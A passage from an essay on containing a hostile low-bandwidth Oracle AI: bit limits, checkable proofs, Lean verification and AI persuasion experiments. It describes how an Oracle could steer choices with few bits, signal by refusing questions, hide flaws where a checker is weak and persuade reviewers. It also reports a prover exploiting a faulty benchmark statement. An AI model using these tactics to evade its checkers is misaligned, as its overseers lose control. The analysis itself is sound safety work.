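Fischer's answer is convincing for a narrow task, such as writing software to a detailed specification, but weaker for more ambitious requests. Another commenter doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare among plans that decisively affect the world, because most such plans involve technology powerful enough to take over the world.

Gwern also argued that a single bit can matter when the base risk is high. Suppose the cancer plan could use either of two respectable databases, one of which tends to leave its users exposed. An Oracle with one bit of influence could choose the riskier database every time and give reasons that look sound. A commenter objected that this example gives the Oracle control of the one bit that matters most. Under Fischer's method, a one-bit Oracle chooses between two complete plans that survived a random filter, and it can't influence which two survive.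 If half of all acceptable plans use the riskier database, at least one of the two will use it 75 percent of the time, so the Oracle can raise the chance of that choice from 50 to 75 percent, but not to 100 percent.

A fixed list can give the Oracle more control. In the dam example, a coin toss would have chosen the flawed design half the time, so p was already 50 percent, and a hostile Oracle could double it to 100 percent with one bit. Doubling a risk of one in a billion hardly matters. But if some faction already has a 30 percent chance of seizing the AI, and the wrong answer would help it, one bit could raise that chance to 60 percent.

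### Short messages that unlock something large

A short message can be enough to do harm if the receiver already has almost everything else needed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had conjectured that each additional bit of information would give a system at most one more bit of control over the world, but he found a counterexample involving a password.

A channel might pass on a million-bit message only if the sender includes the correct 50-bit password. A sender who knows the password can deliver all million bits, while one who guesses at random has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of getting it right and so delivers about a billionth of a bit on average. If the sender is a person with a million-bit program ready to run on a locked machine, an Oracle that knows the password needs only 50 bits to make the program run.

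The counting bound still holds. A random 50-bit message has a probability p = 2⁻⁵⁰ of opening the lock, and there are 2⁵⁰ such messages, so the bound is 1 and offers no protection. A 10-bit limit would lower the worst case to 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a trillion. But if the person has already narrowed the password to 1,024 candidates, the Oracle can use the same 10 bits to point to the right one. The person's list has raised p from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1 in 1,024. Users who estimate p therefore have to consider what the receiver knows and owns as well as the content of the messages.

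*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* argues that a short key can do so much only because somebody has already built a world in which it works. A bank password can move a fortune only because there is a bank, an account and a rule connecting the password to the money. In the discussion, one reader gave the example of a login of about 40 bits for the richest account in an online game, which would be useless to anyone who knew nothing about the game. In the essay's simplified model, the key and the knowledge of the rules, written out in full, together always contain more bits than the control they provide. Its author doubts that this is a general law, because regular rules can be written very briefly.

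That reasoning explains the apparent paradox but gives an Oracle's users little protection, because their world is full of locks, stored programs and staff who carry out orders. A list of 32 numbers on paper is harmless. If an engineer later links each number to a program that controls a power station, each message is still only 5 bits long, but p has changed, and so has the damage a message can do. Users have to estimate the risk again whenever the receiver gains new powers.

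### Many short answers

Ten yes-or-no answers a day for a year add up to 3,650 bits, or about 365 words at 10 bits a word. If a disaster can depend on the whole series, there are 2³⁶⁵⁰ possible messages. With a p of one in a billion, the counting bound stops giving any protection after 30 answers, or three days of use.

The total risk is far lower if each answer is dangerous only by itself. Suppose a random answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster, whatever the earlier answers were. The Oracle can at most double that chance for each answer, so the risk over the year is at most 3,650 × 2 in a billion, or about 1 in 137,000. The multiplying calculation applies when answers are harmless separately but harmful together, as when two Oracles each supply half of a dangerous message.

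Users also tend to choose each question based on earlier answers, which gives the Oracle some influence over what they ask next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* covers the equivalent case in statistics, where the result of each step of an analysis can determine the next step. The lengths of the results add up, so five 10-bit results count as 50 bits even if each step depended on the one before.

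Quantilizers are also weak in repeated games, as MIRI notes. A 0.1-quantilizer can make any one action up to 10 times more likely. If it makes ten decisions separately, it can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10¹⁰ times more likely. It could bring the limit back to a factor of 10 by ranking complete ten-step plans and drawing once from the best tenth, but it would then have to fix the whole plan in advance, including its response to each possible event.

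Refusing to answer can also send information. A commenter under *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that an Oracle could send one bit per question by choosing which questions to answer, and thought that a kilobyte might be enough to take over the world. At ten questions a day, sending a kilobyte would take a little over two years. The commenter considered scrapping every Oracle that failed to answer, but worried that its replacements might continue the same plan. Fischer agreed about the danger and thought it could be considerably worse if an Oracle lured users into asking more questions or relaxing the filter.

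Unless users can rule out such combinations, they have to count every answer the Oracle ever gives toward a single limit. If p is one in a billion and the highest acceptable risk is one in a million, that limit is nine yes-or-no answers. An Oracle that gives ten answers a day would reach it on the first day.

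## Hints that can be checked

The counting bound assumes that users act on any message they receive. They are much safer if they can test whether an answer is right. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is the product of two smaller numbers. He reportedly said that finding them had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone told that one of them is 193,707,721 can confirm it in a few minutes by long division, which gives exactly 761,838,257,287.

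If an Oracle had supplied Cole's smaller factor, which takes 28 bits to write, the division would be just as conclusive, because a wrong factor leaves a remainder whoever suggested it. A short output like this is a checkable hint, meaning one that a test can confirm without anyone having to trust its source.

Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a piece of evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 has a factor between 1 and a billion is a question in NP, and the factor is the witness. Whether a school can schedule its classes without clashes is another, and a timetable without clashes is the witness.

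The definition doesn't guarantee a short proof for a "no" answer. If the Oracle replies that no timetable can avoid every clash, the school may have nothing short to check. Similarly, engineers can test a hint that a program has a fault in line 412, but they can't easily test a claim that it has no faults. If users treat an unproved "no" as if the Oracle had not answered, they lose only the help that the answer might have given them.

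### Trying every hint

Suppose a hint is b bits long and the checker has a test that accepts or rejects the result it leads to. There are only 2ᵇ possible hints, so the checker could try them one by one without any AI and stop at the first that passes. If any b-bit hint passes, this search will find one. The Oracle's hint therefore only saves the checker some searching.

| Length of hint | Possible hints | Longest search at one test a second | At a billion tests a second |
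|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 20 bits | about a million | 12 days | a thousandth of a second |
| 28 bits | about 268 million | 8.5 years | a quarter of a second |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years | 37 years |

These are the longest possible searches. If only one hint works and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, the average search takes half as long. The value of a hint also depends on how long each test takes. Ten bits save a computer almost no time when each test is a division, but they could save a thousand years of trials if each test were a year-long clinical trial.

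A hostile Oracle can't get a false result past the test, so a false hint wastes one test. The checker's own search could also have reached any result that a true hint leads to, so any danger in that result was already present in the search. This reasoning holds only if wrong answers fail the test. The hint must also go straight into the test, because a person who reads a long hint first might be persuaded to skip it. A program can run the test and discard whatever fails before anyone sees it.

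The Oracle can still choose among valid results. If 1,024 of the million or so 20-bit hints pass the check, it has 10 bits of choice left. The counting bound applies to those 10 bits, so a valid but dangerous result remains possible.

Users can sometimes word a question so that only one answer is valid, for example by asking for the smallest factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 greater than 1. A computer can quickly confirm that both of Cole's factors are prime, so the checker can be sure that the smaller one is the answer. A request for a bridge design that meets the building code, however, has an enormous number of valid answers. Fischer's random filter is one way to reduce that number.

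### Very short proofs of hard claims

The same argument also limits how short a checkable hint can be. If every "yes" to some type of question had a 20-bit witness, a computer could settle any question of that type by testing all of the roughly one million possible witnesses. This search stays manageable even if the witness grows slowly with the question. For a question of length n, a witness of log₂(n) bits has only about n possible values to try.

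The hardest questions in NP are "NP-complete", which means that a quick method for one of them would yield a quick method for every question in NP. A general version of the timetable problem is one of them. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for these questions. If they are right, the witnesses can't all be short enough for a computer to try every possible one quickly.

A conversation might achieve more than a single message. In an interactive proof, a verifier with an ordinary computer and random coin tosses questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim at least two thirds of the time, and no prover may convince it of a false claim more than one third of the time. Repeating the conversation makes both kinds of error rarer.

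Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad studied "laconic" provers, which may send only a few bits, in 1998. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, restate the two main theorems. Let b be the total number of bits from the prover, m the number of messages in both directions, and n the length of the question. Then

AM(b, m) ⊆ BPTIME(poly(2ᵇ, mᵐ, n)),

IP(b, m) ⊆ BPTIME(poly(2ᵇ, mᵐ, n))ᴺᴾ.

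AM(b, m) is the class of questions that have such proofs when the verifier reveals its coin tosses. The first theorem shows that a program that uses random numbers can answer any of these questions without a prover, in time polynomial in 2ᵇ, mᵐ and n. When the number of messages is fixed, this takes about as long as trying every hint. IP(b, m) is the larger class in which the verifier may keep its coin tosses secret. For this class, the same time limit applies only if the program can also use an imaginary device that answers NP questions instantly.

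If a verifier keeps its random choices secret, a prover can establish something difficult with very few bits. Suppose that two wiring diagrams each have 100 labelled junctions, and the prover claims that no relabelling would turn one diagram into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick a diagram, scrambles its labels, shows the result to the prover and asks which diagram it came from. If the claim is true, the prover can always tell. If the claim is false, the scrambled diagram is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover is right only half the time. Over twenty rounds, a prover making a false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly every time.

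No known method settles every question of this kind in polynomial time, yet the prover sends only one bit per round. The enumeration argument fails here because the verifier already knows the right answer to its own question and would learn nothing by trying both. The evidence is that the prover knew the answer without seeing the coin.

Each of these bits is weak evidence, and Goldreich and colleagues report a result that measures how weak. Suppose a one-bit proof succeeds with probability c on true claims and at most s on false ones. If s is less than c/2, a program using random numbers can answer the question without the prover by guessing the prover's bit. The guess passes at least c/2 of the time on a true claim, which is more often than any answer would pass on a false one. For questions that no such program can answer, s must therefore be at least c/2, so a one-bit proof cannot make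 false claims less than half as likely to pass as true ones.

For constants with 1 > c² > s > c/2 > 0, one-bit provers can prove exactly the claims in the class called statistical zero knowledge, in which a proof reveals practically nothing except that the claim is true. The wiring diagram problem is in this class. Researchers have good reason to think the class contains no NP-complete questions.

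For longer messages, their results depend on whether the prover always succeeds on true claims. If it does, they prove that

IP⁺(b) ⊆ coNTIME(2ᵇ · poly(n)).

If b bits from the prover are enough, every false claim has a refutation that a program can check in time 2ᵇ multiplied by some polynomial in n. If b only had to grow in proportion to log n for an NP-complete question, every "no" would have a quickly checkable witness, as every "yes" does. For example, whenever a timetable without clashes is impossible, there would be a short proof that it is. Most researchers doubt this, although nobody has ruled it out.

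If the prover sometimes fails on true claims, the theorem becomes

IP(b, m) ⊆ coAM(2ᵇ · poly(mᵐ, n), O(m)).

The refutation is now a conversation with public coin tosses, and its number of messages is proportional to m. So if all of NP had interactive proofs with a fixed number of messages and only O(log n) bits from the prover, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most theorists expect each level to be harder than the one below. A weaker collapse would follow even if the prover could send a fixed power of log n bits, such as (log n)², which is about 400 bits for a question a million bits long.

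Given these theorems, very short proofs of hard claims are unlikely but still possible, because the theorems rest on unproved conjectures. The theorems also describe how proof length grows with question length, so they don't give a minimum length for any particular question. Someone setting an output limit can still expect that a checkable answer to a hard question will usually need about as many bits as an ordinary witness. For example, a timetable for a thousand lessons won't fit into ten bits.

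### Length and checkability

An output limit makes an answer short, which is not the same as making it possible to check.

| | A test can confirm it | The checker has to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | A factor of a large number | One bit saying which of two policies is better |
| **Long** | A formal proof | A strategy for a company or a government |

Enumerating the possible answers doesn't help the checker choose between two policies, because she has no test to tell her which is right. A government could try each policy in a different region, but the results might take years and might not hold elsewhere.

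A formal proof can run to millions of symbols without giving the AI a way to persuade anyone, because a program checks it against fixed rules. The main technical risk is a fault in that program. A strategy is also long, but assessing it requires judgement.

A tight limit on output can make an answer harder to check. If an untrusted Oracle outputs a single bit indicating that a conjecture is true, users have no reason to believe it. If a thousand-page formal proof comes with that bit, the answer is as trustworthy as the verifier that checks the proof. Users who want a short answer can run the proof through the verifier and see only the result, so that they receive one verified bit.

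### Reading a few places of a long proof

The verifier may not need to read the whole proof either. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes the proof in a redundant form, and the verifier tosses coins to choose a few places to read. Goldreich and colleagues define such a system as one where every true claim has some proof that the verifier accepts with probability at least c, and where the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most s, whatever the prover writes.

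Spot checks can easily miss an error in an ordinary proof. If one line in a million is wrong, reading twenty random lines gives a 1-in-50,000 chance of finding it. The redundant form spreads an error across the text. For example, the prover can treat a list of 1,000 numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and write out the polynomial's value at a million points, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 points. If the prover changes one number on the list, at least 99.9 percent of the written values change, so a single random reading will almost certainly land on a changed value.

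A complete system must also check that the written values come from a polynomial and that the encoded proof obeys the rules of logic. In the early 1990s computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, which guarantees that such a system exists for every problem in NP. The verifier reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is, and rejects any proof of a false claim at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

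Probabilistically checkable proofs are consistent with the evidence that laconic provers can't prove NP-complete claims, because a written proof stays the same whatever the verifier decides to read. A live prover sees the questions and can tailor its replies to them. Users who relied on a probabilistically checkable proof from an AI would therefore have to store it where the AI could not alter it before choosing which parts to read.

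Cryptography offers a substitute for that storage. Goldreich and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Joe Kilian, which shows that NP statements can be verified in very short exchanges if strong collision-resistant hash functions exist. The prover first sends a short fingerprint of its whole written proof, then reveals the parts the verifier requests, with evidence that they match the fingerprint. A prover that could find two texts with the same fingerprint could cheat. Theorists call such an exchange an argument instead of a proof, because it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Users who fear an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle would have to assume that it can't break the hash function.

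None of these methods works on ordinary prose, because a false sentence on page 40 leaves every other page unchanged. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human checker, is meant to let the checker read only a small part of a less formal argument.

### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

People who have a formal proof usually run the verifier over all of it, because a computer can read it quickly. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

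A verifier can establish that a result is true long before anyone understands why. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, by proving that solutions can break down in finite time. By OpenAI's account, its agents found the proof about 88 hours after it launched the first of them, and translating the result into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. The written version is 166 pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned very little from it.

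A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

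Reports differ slightly on how much of the collection a machine has checked. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42 percent, which matches 300 out of 722. A company representative quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

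Errors appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI with noticing the problem, while Infobae's later report credits outside experts.

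Checking the remaining manuscripts by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. A colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first.

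The collection also shows how much choice an AI can retain when every published result is valid. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the suspicion is right, the model chose what to prove as well as how to prove it, and Lean does not limit what a model chooses to prove. In pure mathematics this may only waste people's time, but it would matter more if the results were designs for machines or drugs.

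### Proofs attached to practical answers

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose extending machine-checked proof to everyday decisions. In their scheme, called proof-carrying output, an AI returns its answer with a proof that a program can check. A named authority first publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. The AI's output y complies with the rule for the signed input documents x exactly when φ(x, y) = 1.

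For an income tax return, x would be the taxpayer's documents, y the amount due and φ the tax rules. The AI would have to prove that the rules produce that amount from those documents. Anyone using the answer would check the proof with an independent validator, and a persuasive covering letter would not affect the result.

Before acting on the output, the user records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment covers the query, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the validator. The user can keep the proof private until an audit. The record makes it hard to deny later what the AI advised and which check the answer passed, but it cannot reverse the effects of a bad decision.

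Avni and colleagues built working versions of their method for tax calculation, the compliance of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. The method handles only rules that a computer can always decide, including rules about signals measured over a limited period, and excludes free prose. It can't detect a forged payslip, because the proof only connects the answer to the documents. Avni and colleagues leave the correctness of the published rule to others.

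### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Every verifier can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended.

Suppose engineers ask for a proof that a dam will withstand every flood on a list, but a file fails to load and the list is empty. The statement is then true of any dam, however weak, because there are no floods on the list to withstand. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for an AI that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, which list this kind of error as the most common translation failure. Under these instructions, the AI must not weaken a claim to make it provable. If it can't prove the original claim, it must leave a visible gap.

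A faulty definition can have the same effect. On the Lean community's forum, Morrison (2025) criticised a draft definition of a smooth geometric object. It had a place for the smoothness condition, but any proposition could fill it, even 1 + 1 = 3. Someone could have proved theorems about "smooth" objects that had nothing to do with smoothness.

AIs trained to find proofs do exploit such mistakes. In another discussion on the forum, Rute and Zhu (2025) describe a problem from miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, whose formal version was wrong. Two development teams had missed the mistake, and one team's program, DeepSeek Prover v2, had apparently used it to "solve" the problem. The program was searching for a proof that Lean would accept, and the faulty statement made one easy to find, so it need not have intended to deceive anyone.

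The explanation that accompanies a verified result can be wrong even when the formal statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only the false proof and the message that Lean had verified it would have trusted a bad argument.

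Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version assumes five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the Lean proof is no evidence for the written argument. This matters for an untrusted AI because its users may rely on its explanation for purposes that the theorem doesn't cover.

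They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can always translate it correctly. People can still examine one particular statement, which is usually far shorter than its proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examines ten results that OpenAI released in August, divides the work in the same way. Lean provides a strong check on the derivation, and people have to establish what the statement means.

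Several projects have made that examination easier. *LeanMarathon* (2026) has an AI reviewer compare the formal theorem with the original before any proving begins, because all later work is wasted if the formal theorem is wrong. *EconCSLib* (2026) shows a person both versions side by side, along with a back-translation of the Lean code into ordinary notation by an AI that has not seen the original paper. A mismatch between the back-translation and the original is a warning sign. Errors at this stage were still the most common problem the project found. In some cases, the formal version assumed something it was supposed to prove. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) treats a surprisingly easy proof as another warning sign, because if a famous theorem can be proved in three lines, its formal version probably does not match the original.

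These precautions are much weaker if the untrusted AI also does the reviewing. It is safer for people to write and agree on the formal statement before the AI starts work, as they can for a well-known problem, because the AI then cannot influence what the verifier will confirm. Even so, *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) identifies comparing statements as a new bottleneck, now that AIs can easily produce acceptable Lean code. A theorem about prime numbers may need only a few familiar definitions, but a formal statement that a power grid is safe would need thousands, covering equipment, weather and human behaviour. The people checking it would have to judge whether anything important was missing.

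## Long plans and the persuasion of the checker

Most advice people would want from an Oracle can't be turned into a theorem. Suppose a city asks for a plan to move its hospital into a new building, and the Oracle returns 200 steps covering contracts, staff, equipment and the order in which the wards close. This is a complex plan, meaning an output of many connected steps whose worth depends on judgements the checker can't test one by one before acting. Length alone doesn't make an output complex, since a program can check a million-line formal proof.

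The steps of the hospital plan depend on one another. Step 40 orders backup generators for the new building, and step 120 sets the date when intensive care moves in. Each looks sensible, but if the generators arrive a week after the patients, a power cut could kill people. A checker who spends a minute on each step finishes in under three and a half hours. Checking all 19,900 pairs of steps at the same rate would take her more than eight 40-hour weeks, and there are about 1.3 million sets of three. An experienced checker would skip most combinations because most steps are unrelated, so she could easily miss a harmful combination that looked irrelevant.

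She also has to decide before she sees the results. Long division confirms Cole's factor within minutes, but nobody will know how good the hospital plan is until the patients have moved. Moving one ward first as a trial would show whether the city had enough ambulances for one ward, but not whether it had enough for thirty.

The Oracle also chooses what to mention. It might name two oxygen suppliers in the plan and describe both accurately, but omit that they fill their tankers at the same depot. The checker could confirm every sentence and still not learn that a fire at the depot would cut off both supplies. Gwern's cancer plan had this kind of gap, because it included databases but did not mention passwords.

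### One flaw among 200 steps

Suppose the checker misses each flaw with a 1 percent chance, independently of the others. If each of the 200 steps contains a flaw, she has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, chance of catching them all, and about an 87 percent chance of missing at least one. She would probably reject a plan after finding 198 flaws in it, so this figure matters mainly if she corrects the flaws she finds and uses the rest of the plan.

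An honest author makes fewer mistakes. If each step has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw, the plan has four flaws on average. The chance that the checker misses at least one is only about 4 percent, so her review is a good defence against accidental flaws.

A hostile author needs only one flaw and can choose where to put it. Suppose a former nurse checks a 200-step plan. She misses half of all flaws in the two steps about electrical contracts, but only 0.5 percent of flaws in the other 198. Her average miss rate across the steps is still about 1 percent, but an author who knows her background can put the flaw in one of those two steps and succeed half the time.

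The counting bound also shows why a low average miss rate is not enough. Choosing one step out of 200 takes 7.6 bits, and the checker's miss rate on her worst step can be up to 200 times her average. Since 200 × 1 percent is more than 100 percent, she could miss 1 percent of flaws on average and still miss every flaw in one step. To guarantee from her average alone that a hostile flaw has at most a 1 percent chance of getting through, she would have to miss no more than one flaw in 20,000. The city would do better to find out where she is weak. A second checker who understands electrical contracts would help far more than a second nurse.

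More steps give an author more places to hide an error, and a longer output has more room to persuade the checker to approve it. It also has room for the reasons that make an honest plan understandable. If the plan gives only a Sunday date for moving intensive care, the checker has to accept or reject the date. If it includes the reason, that the hospital schedules the fewest operations on Sundays, she can look up the schedule, and she will know to change the date if the schedule changes. A strict limit on length removes that explanation along with the persuasion.

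### How much talking helps an AI persuade

Researchers have measured the persuasive effect of longer messages in large experiments on political opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

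Ordinary online workers moved opinions 4.7 points further than the neutral chat. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points after choosing the topics and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AIs moved them about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader.

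In the second experiment, the researchers put something close to an output limit on some of the AIs, making them write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying. They also brought back 43 debaters and coached them for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Shift compared with a neutral chat |
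|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 9.7 points |
| AI with limited length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 13 to 14 points |

The limit removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters but left about seven tenths of its persuasive effect. The limited AI wrote roughly 350 words over a whole conversation, compared with 1,900 for the unrestricted one. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The limit also wasn't strict by the standards of a low-bandwidth Oracle, since 350 words carry about 3,500 bits at 10 bits per word.

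Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants were also very poor at spotting falsehoods. Their impression that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

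The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by 1.6, or 54 percent, to between four and five per conversation. The coached debaters were still as persuasive as the limited AI, which made twelve.

An earlier, larger study by some of the same researchers had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from psychology, reframing an issue in moral terms and the sympathetic questioning known as deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional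 factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Giving a model personal information about its reader added only 0.43 points on average. This somewhat eases the worry that an AI would find each checker's individual weaknesses, but these models had only a few facts about each reader, such as age, politics and stated opinion.

Choosing among several candidate replies made more difference. The researchers trained a program to predict how far a reply would move the reader, generated at least 12 candidates at every turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Picking one reply from 12 applies about 3.6 bits of selection pressure. This raised the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, and it matched or beat a much larger commercial model. The techniques that made models more persuasive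 also made their claims less accurate.

These effects fade. One month after the 2025 conversations, between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift remained. In a follow-up to the 2026 experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A waiting period before any decision would therefore help a checker, but a month might leave more than a third of the persuasion in place. If the city signs the hospital contracts on the day it receives the plan, the effect has no time to fade before the city commits.

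Talking can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment of 2026, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to experienced fundraisers for the charity gave 7 pence more than the control group. The stake was small, and the researchers found no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months.

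### Short messages and warned readers

A single message can persuade without any conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some people only read a 200-word argument written by an AI, or roughly 2,000 bits. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for one model and 52 percent more for another, which means the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) summarizes a finding by Goldstein and colleagues that AI-written propaganda can be as persuasive as propaganda written by humans.

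In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested shorter outputs and warnings directly. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, had an AI argue against it, and measured the fall in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. In their first study, with 1,290 people, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
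|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

The brief version used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and was no less effective. In a second study with 903 people, a single tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, a full conversation by 14.6, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. The researchers estimated that one message had 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent.

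The brevity result is consistent with the finding that claims matter. The brief AI made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the political experiments, making fewer claims would reduce the effect by about 2.6 points, but the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

The warning also had no detectable effect, although the data are consistent with a drop of up to about six points. Distrust of AI reduced persuasion only modestly. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, people with relatively low trust in AI still shifted by 10.7 points. But in all of these conversations, the AI was arguing against beliefs that were mostly false, so people who changed their minds because of good evidence, even from a source they distrusted, did not necessarily make a mistake.

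Experience may help more than a warning. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared AIs with human persuaders who were paid for success. The AI's advantage shrank as participants had more conversations. People who had resisted a deceptive AI complied much less afterwards, but they did not become similarly resistant to human persuaders. If this holds for harder decisions, a checker could benefit from practising on AIs that try to mislead her.

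Longer arguments are also more persuasive to AIs, so an AI checker may not be safer than a human one. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), AI agents tried to change other agents' answers, and longer texts succeeded more often, especially on factual questions. The benefit diminished when the texts became very long.

None of these experiments tested a trained checker who knew that her source might be hostile and whose job was to refuse bad advice. The participants were volunteers who had minutes to judge opinions rather than a 200-step plan, and most had little to lose by changing their minds. An expert might resist better, and in the 2026 political experiments the AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). But the AIs in these experiments were less capable than the arbitrarily intelligent Oracle that the low-bandwidth design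 is meant to contain, and they could not wait years for the right moment.

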